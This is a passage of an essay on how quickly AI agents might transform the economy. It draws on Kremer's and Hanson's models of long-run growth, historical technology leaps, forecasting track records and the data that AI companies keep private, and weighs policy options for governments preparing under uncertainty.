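All these cases are from the last few centuries, when growth was already fast by historical standards. Over a much longer period, growth has sped up. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer studied population and output over the last million years. According to Ord, Kremer found that both grew faster as population rose, at a rate roughly proportional to the number of people alive.

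Kremer's explanation is that more people have more ideas, and that in a poor farming society better ideas lead to more people. In the simplest version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population, P, and population grows in step with technology. Then

dP/dt = gP²

where g is a constant. This is the growth equation from the first section with r = 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the population takes 1,000 years to double from 100 million to 200 million, it takes 500 years to reach 400 million and 250 years to reach 800 million, and it goes to infinity after 2,000 years.

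Kremer found some support for the mechanism in geography. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, and from each other. When European ships reconnected them thousands of years later, the regions with room for more people generally had more advanced technology. Tasmania, which had the smallest population, had the simplest tools. But the comparison has only a handful of cases, and the regions differed in crops, animals and climate.

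The model worked until about 1960. That year the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population data and calculated that it would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. World population is now about 8.3 billion. Its growth rate peaked at just over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent.

An accelerating curve fitted the data for a very long time, then stopped fitting within a few years. It stopped because higher income, which had once increased population growth, began to reduce it, not because food or space ran short. Little in the curve before 1960 suggested that this would happen. If AI workers restore the link between income and labour, Kremer's history is evidence that the resulting feedback loop can accelerate for a long time, though with people this took thousands of years.

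### Hanson's growth modes

In a 2000 paper, Hanson fitted world output over two million years with a few periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes. The table uses his rounded doubling times and applies the two past jumps between modes to the present.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 224,000 years | |
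| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| A next mode, by analogy | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 250 times |

Hanson also argues that each change of mode took less time than one doubling in the old mode. Farming economies doubled every 900 years, and industry transformed the leading ones within about two centuries. By the same rule, the next change would take less than 15 years.

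He claimed only that the pattern "weakly" suggests a new mode within the next century, and even that may be too strong, since two jumps are very few to draw a rule from. The theory also doesn't explain why a jump should be 60-fold or 250-fold instead of threefold, so the forecast of weeks or months depends entirely on assuming that the past ratios will repeat.

The data are also poor. Estimates of world population in 10,000 BC range from about 1 million to 10 million, and estimates of output at that time are mostly guesses about population and living standards. Even for Britain in the first three decades of the nineteenth century, economists have put productivity growth anywhere from 0.35 to 1.3 percent a year. Data this rough can fit both Kremer's smooth acceleration and Hanson's steps, although the two predict different things. World output is also now growing more slowly than Hanson's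 industrial mode implies. At today's rate of about 3 percent a year, it doubles in 23 years, not 15.

The long-run record counts against one argument for slow change. Some economists regard growth of a few percent a year as a kind of natural limit, because rich countries have stayed near 2 percent per person for 150 years. In 1700, the same reasoning would have put the limit at a tenth of a percent, based on many more centuries of evidence, yet growth later rose well above that.

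### Technologies that jumped ahead of their trend

The view that the decisive change will take days to months depends on capability leaping, not just growing quickly. AI Impacts looked for past leaps in 37 technological trends and reported in 2020 that ten events had clearly delivered more than a century of progress at the previous rate in one step. About a third of the trends had at least one such event.

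The researchers picked many of the trends after hearing that something abrupt had happened in them, so a randomly chosen technology would be less likely to have a leap than one in their sample. The result still shows that leaps do happen, though rarely, and that steady progress in the past doesn't rule one out.

Some sudden technical advances took much longer to affect the economy. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as any earlier explosive. They changed warfare at once, but in 1970, 25 years later, nuclear power supplied only about 2 percent of the world's electricity. In 1858, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic cut the time to send a message from more than a week to hours, but it failed within weeks, and there was no lasting connection until 1866.

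The atomic bomb fits Yudkowsky's view better than most economic history does. A single project with a secret lead produced a decisive military advantage, and nobody could have predicted it from GDP figures. But the project took about three years and needed huge factories to separate uranium and make plutonium. A software explosion would have to do without that kind of construction, or use chips that already exist.

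### Which features predict speed

The cases cover an enormous range of speeds, although they don't all measure the same thing.

| Case | What grew | Doubling time at that pace | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1700–1870 | Output per person | 145 years | Decades |
| US manufacturing, 1919–1929 | Productivity | 13 years | Decades |
| Four East Asian economies, 1960–1995 | Output per person | 12 years | Decades |
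| China, three decades from 1978 | Output | 7 years | Years, for a follower |
| US economy, 1941–1943 | Output | 4 years | Years |
| US military aircraft, 1939–1944 | Yearly production | 11 months | Years |

No economy has transformed within months. The only historical support for the view that AI agents could transform one that quickly comes from leaps in single technologies and Hanson's extrapolation. The lack of precedent doesn't refute this view, because its defenders expect the decisive change to happen before the economy responds, and no earlier technology could do research on itself.

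Change was slow where people had to discover how to use a technology and replace equipment that still worked. It was fast where somebody had already proved the design and a buyer would pay for everything producers could make. These conditions matter more than the age of the technology. Electric motors, for example, spread slowly through American factories but quickly through Japanese ones within the same few decades.

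AI agents meet some of the conditions that made earlier transformations fast. They run on computers that firms already own, and investors have paid for chips well ahead of revenue, much as the government paid for bomber factories. But there is no proven design yet for a firm that relies on agents. The transition could therefore plausibly be slow for several years while a few firms find out what works, then much faster as others copy them. In that case, the time between the first firm to get a large, lasting gain from agents and the tenth to get the same gain by copying would be a better measure of the transition's speed than the number of firms that have tried AI.

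## Why foresight about a fast transition is hard to build in advance

Much of the evidence about a fast transition becomes clear only once the transition is under way. For example, we can't measure how quickly firms copy a successful use of agents until some firm has one worth copying. This delay has several causes, and better forecasting would fix only some of them.

### Small errors grow

Suppose three forecasters agree on the growth equation, dA/dt = kA^r, and agree that AI software is now improving at a rate of one doubling a year. They disagree only slightly about r. If A starts at 1, these are their forecasts:

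| r | After 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 3.7 | 11.6 | 82 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 1.1 | 2.05 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3,250 |

After a year, the highest of the three forecasts is only 5 percent above the lowest. Nobody could detect a gap that small, since published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. After eight years, the highest forecast is 40 times the lowest. Waiting for better data doesn't help much, because by the time the forecasts clearly differ, AI has improved more than tenfold in all three.

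Dates are easier to forecast than levels. If r is 1.1, someone who assumes it is 1 will be wrong by a factor of 13 about A's level after eight years. But they will be wrong by only about two years about when A reaches 256, which will take about six years instead of the eight they expected. A two-year error is small in ordinary planning, but it is most of the time available in a transition that takes three years.

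### The deciding numbers are private

Cunningham and colleagues think the most important measurement may be the strength of the software loop, tracked over time to see when it might cross the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. AI companies have most of the data this requires. The economists list what they would like the companies to publish, including:

| What they ask for | What is public now |
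|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models since 2024 | Uncertain outside estimates |
| Spending on running AI systems that do research | Nothing |
| Spending on experiments, by research area and over time | Estimates for a few companies |
| Staff numbers, split by role and seniority | Total staff |
| Total research spending, with an index of research prices | Computing costs for several companies, but no series over time |
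| Spending on training data | Very little |
| How well AI systems do on real training problems | Benchmark scores |

The price index matters because computing gets cheaper quickly while salaries don't. If a company doubles its research budget, its research effort could more than double or hardly rise, depending on what it buys.

Without these data, estimates remain rough. In a note for METR, two of the paper's economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

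Companies have a reason to keep such numbers secret, as Anthropic did when it removed the evidence METR had found most informative. They might also keep their best models to themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty gave a clear view on what companies would do with AI that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep it internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected internal use mostly cited the advantage over competitors and the shortage of chips, while those who expected a release cited investors' desire for products and revenue.

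If the first group is right, outsiders will know least about AI research just when it is changing fastest.

### Past relationships can break

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a relationship in past data may stop holding when the government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. Economists call this the Lucas critique. A relationship in past data may also stop holding when AI replaces the researchers whose work produced the data.

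Cunningham and colleagues, for example, estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. This works only if both have been growing steadily. Suppose both have long grown threefold a year, so the return is 1. Agents then make research effort grow ninefold a year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. At first, algorithms keep improving at the old pace, because total effort has only just begun to rise faster. An economist who divided the two rates at this point would get 0.5 and conclude that research is running into steep diminishing returns, even though ideas are no harder to find than before.

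Cunningham and colleagues don't expect steady growth to continue if AI starts to accelerate its own progress. They list measuring the return under those conditions as future work.

A better formula would solve only part of the problem, because the return itself might change. Past data reflect how people do research, and agents might waste less effort than people or share more blind spots. The historical estimate could therefore be too low or too high, so the Lucas critique isn't a reason to expect either a fast or a slow transition.

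### Tests run out

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bases his forecasts partly on AI's scores on public tests. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes how quickly models have come close to perfect scores on some of them. On SWE-Bench, where models fix real problems in software projects, the best score rose from about 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent with Claude Mythos Preview. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers using the papers' code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 percent at its release in September 2024 to 95.5 percent fifteen months later, and one of the test's creators declared it solved.

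A test becomes less informative well before anyone declares it solved. Suppose a model gets 50 percent on a test, or one success for every failure. If each new model doubles this ratio, scores go to 67, 80, 89, 94, 97 and 98.5 percent. The ratio grows at a steady rate, but the gains in score shrink from 17 points to 1.5. If progress became twice as fast after the model that scored 94 percent, the next one would score 98.5 instead of 97. Flawed questions could easily hide a difference that small. Clark notes that about 6 percent of the labels in ImageNet, a well-known image test, are wrong or ambiguous.

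He deals with the flaws of individual tests by looking at the trend across many. This helps when the tests have different flaws, but an acceleration could still go unnoticed if many tests reach their limits at about the same time, as METR's time-horizon tasks did this year.

Researchers can write harder tests, and some existing ones still leave room for higher scores. On PostTrainBench, where agents improve small language models, the best agents scored 25 to 28 percent in April 2026, compared with 51 percent for human experts. But a new test starts a new series of results, so researchers need several generations of models to see a trend, and longer to see whether the trend has changed.

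### Little time to learn from experience

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the technological and political changes of the century after 1925 happening in ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

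The danger in a fast transition comes from the things that don't speed up, such as how fast people think and how often committees meet. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the last century at normal speed but being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

The Covid-19 pandemic provides a small example. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If technology were advancing ten times as fast, it would advance as much during a month's delay as it would in ten months at the old pace.

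Institutions also learn by making mistakes and correcting them. Suppose a government takes two years to pass a law and another two to find and fix its flaws. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, the government would make one correction for every 40 years' worth of progress. The fear that AI will outpace people's ability to understand or control it came up in 17 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues.

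### The record of long-range forecasts

For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasts of ten years or more in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* to learn how far ahead people can predict, but found it hard to learn much of value from them.

Many past forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It's unclear whether a chess computer would count, or whether any machine of that time would. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so we can't tell whether a wrong forecast was a confident mistake or a reasonable guess. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the people behind the best-known forecasting exercises nor their funders ever checked the results.

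Even a precise and accurate forecast may show little skill. A 1980 forecast of world population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. To judge how much skill that took, we would need to compare it with the result of a simple method, such as extending the existing trend. Such comparisons are rarely available.

Better evidence has since come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997 to forecast events up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last 25-year period ended in 2022. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead,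 and it fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

So some long-range foresight is possible. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that rarely change, to give forecasters a fair chance, and a fast economic transition would involve rapid change. Their samples were also small, and the forecasters had little time to think.

Their results also show how much a forecaster's grade can depend on luck. Counting Iran as having acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 increases the specialists' advantage, while supposing that a nuclear war happened eliminates it. We will see only one transition to advanced AI, so a forecaster who gets it right may just have been lucky.

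### Forecasts of AI

Forecasts of AI itself have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022. Some were subject experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall.

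However, both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models scored much higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did, possibly because good forecasters usually start from how often things have happened before, which works well until a trend speeds up.

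These were forecasts of test scores, so they don't show that the same people also underestimated AI's effect on the economy. And when the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027*, it found that it had overestimated the pace of progress.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have moved their predictions for general AI both earlier and later. They predict when someone will announce the first general AI system, which must pass a long conversation test and several others, including a robotics task. The expected date moved much closer in the early 2020s. By February 2025 it was mid-2030, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In July 2026 it was October 2032, so the expected wait had grown from about five and a half years to more than six, even though AI had improved a great deal in between.

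Forecasters should revise their forecasts as evidence comes in, but a date that can move by two years in less than a year and a half is a poor basis for a plan that takes five years to carry out.

### How far apart forecasters are today

Current forecasts are hard to compare because forecasters answer different questions. Clark sees at least a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He says this would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". In a 2025 pilot study for METR, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would start growing three times as fast by 2029.

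| Forecaster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | Will an AI system be able to build its successor alone by the end of 2028? | at least 60% |
| Experts in METR's pilot, August 2025 | Will effective compute grow three times as fast by 2029? | 20% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the same pilot | The same | 8% (median) |
| Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Will AI go from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year? | 30% |
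| Metaculus, July 2026 | When will the first general AI system arrive? | October 2032 |

The first three answers are compatible. AI might be able to do all of AI research in 2028 without progress tripling in speed, for example because experiments still take time, and Lifland's estimate doesn't cover when the automated coder will arrive. But the superforecasters' 8 percent now looks low. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is a different measure and falls short of a tripling, but the deadline was still more than two years away.

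People's views also depend on where they work. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw large obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched past objections turn out to be wrong. Sceptics replied that companies exaggerate to attract investors. Both could be true, and people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies.

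Field and colleagues invited 182 people and chose many of them for their work on the subject, so the interviews are better evidence of why people hold their views than of how common each view is. The interviews also took place before most of this year's progress in AI agents.

### Preparing before the evidence is clear

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above 50 percent, and think it could well start in the next ten years. They argue that governments shouldn't wait until they are certain, because by the time they are, it will be too late to prepare. They compare waiting to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. They say much of the preparation would cost little if the explosion never came. For example, governments could train specialists and let officials who work on sensitive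 matters use the best AI models.

A small chance each year also adds up. If the chance of an event is f each year, and the years are independent, its chance over T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 5 percent chance of happening each year has about a 40 percent chance of happening within ten years. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate, so a government that looks only one year ahead could keep putting off preparation.

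The weakness of this argument is that the cheapest measures may not matter most. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, which would be expensive. They suggest speeding up work on algorithms now to leave less room for a sudden leap later. That could make the transition smoother or just make it happen sooner, depending on quantities that nobody has measured well.

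They would leave a problem to later AI systems if the help will arrive before the problem does and people will still be able to act by then. Looking for new drugs by hand today, for example, has limited value if AI will soon do it far better.

Some opportunities won't last that long. The United States and China could agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, since each should prefer a guaranteed fifth of the benefits to a one-in-five chance of getting them all. Once one country has won, it has little reason to share. Someone could also use AI to seize power before there are more capable systems that could help prevent it.

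This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it requires forecasting the order in which problems and solutions will arrive, which is difficult. Help that arrives in time might also go unused. Officials may lack permission to use the best systems, and politicians may ignore advice they dislike.

### Agreeing on warning signs

If AI advances in modest steps, people may never agree that something unusual has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers.

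Company reports from August show how hard this trigger would be to apply. By Anthropic's ratings, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, well below half. At OpenAI, agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, or about three-quarters of the total. Whether the trigger has already been reached therefore depends on the measure.

In interviews by Field and colleagues, one person proposed watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff already report larger gains than that in informal polls, although the company's progress has only about doubled in speed. Another interviewee, who works on forecasting, said that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it matches the danger people worry about.

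A warning also has to come early enough to act on. Suppose the share of research that AI does doubles every six months, and governments need two years to organise a response. To be ready when the share reaches 50 percent, they would have to start when it is about 3 percent. If they acted at that level, they would respond to many false alarms from technologies that never go much further.

Some interviewees preferred regular reporting to fixed thresholds, because governments could use the information even if AI developed unexpectedly. Such reports could include many of the numbers that Cunningham and colleagues want. But someone would still have to decide when the reports justified action, and companies would probably disagree with that decision if it cost them money.

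### Plans for more than one speed

Governments can also look for policies that would help whether the transition took six months, five years or thirty. The right to inspect unreleased models would be useful at any of these speeds. A retraining programme that takes three years to set up would help only in the two slower cases.

Some rules can take effect automatically when a threshold is crossed, so nobody needs to predict when that will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits on claiming resources in space that would start only once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. A government could likewise pass a law now that extends unemployment benefits whenever job losses exceed a certain level.

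But automatic rules depend on good indicators, and job losses would be a poor one if the decisive change took place inside an AI company before the economy reacted. Policies that suit every speed may also be too weak for any of them. A serious response to a six-month transition might include stopping large training runs, which would be very costly if the transition actually took thirty years. Governments eventually have to decide which speeds to take seriously, and that requires some forecasting.

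### AI forecasters

AI might eventually help with the forecasting too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to outperform the best human forecasters, and suggest that they could earn trust by building a public track record. Developers could train a system on data in date order. After learning from everything up to 2015, it would forecast 2016, see the results and continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse caution that this method could prove difficult and ineffective. Expert human forecasters were still ahead of the best language models in a comparison they cited in 2025.

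A system trained this way would learn from decades in which people did nearly all the research. The Lucas critique would apply to its forecasts as it does to those of economists. A good record on elections or oil prices wouldn't show that it could predict an economy in which AI agents do most of the work. Long-range forecasts also take as long to check when an AI makes them as when a person does.

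AI forecasters could be more useful once a fast transition is under way. If companies produced a new generation of models every month, an AI forecaster could compare its predictions with the results and adjust twelve times a year. The improved forecasts could help governments react, but they would come too late for anything that takes years to build.
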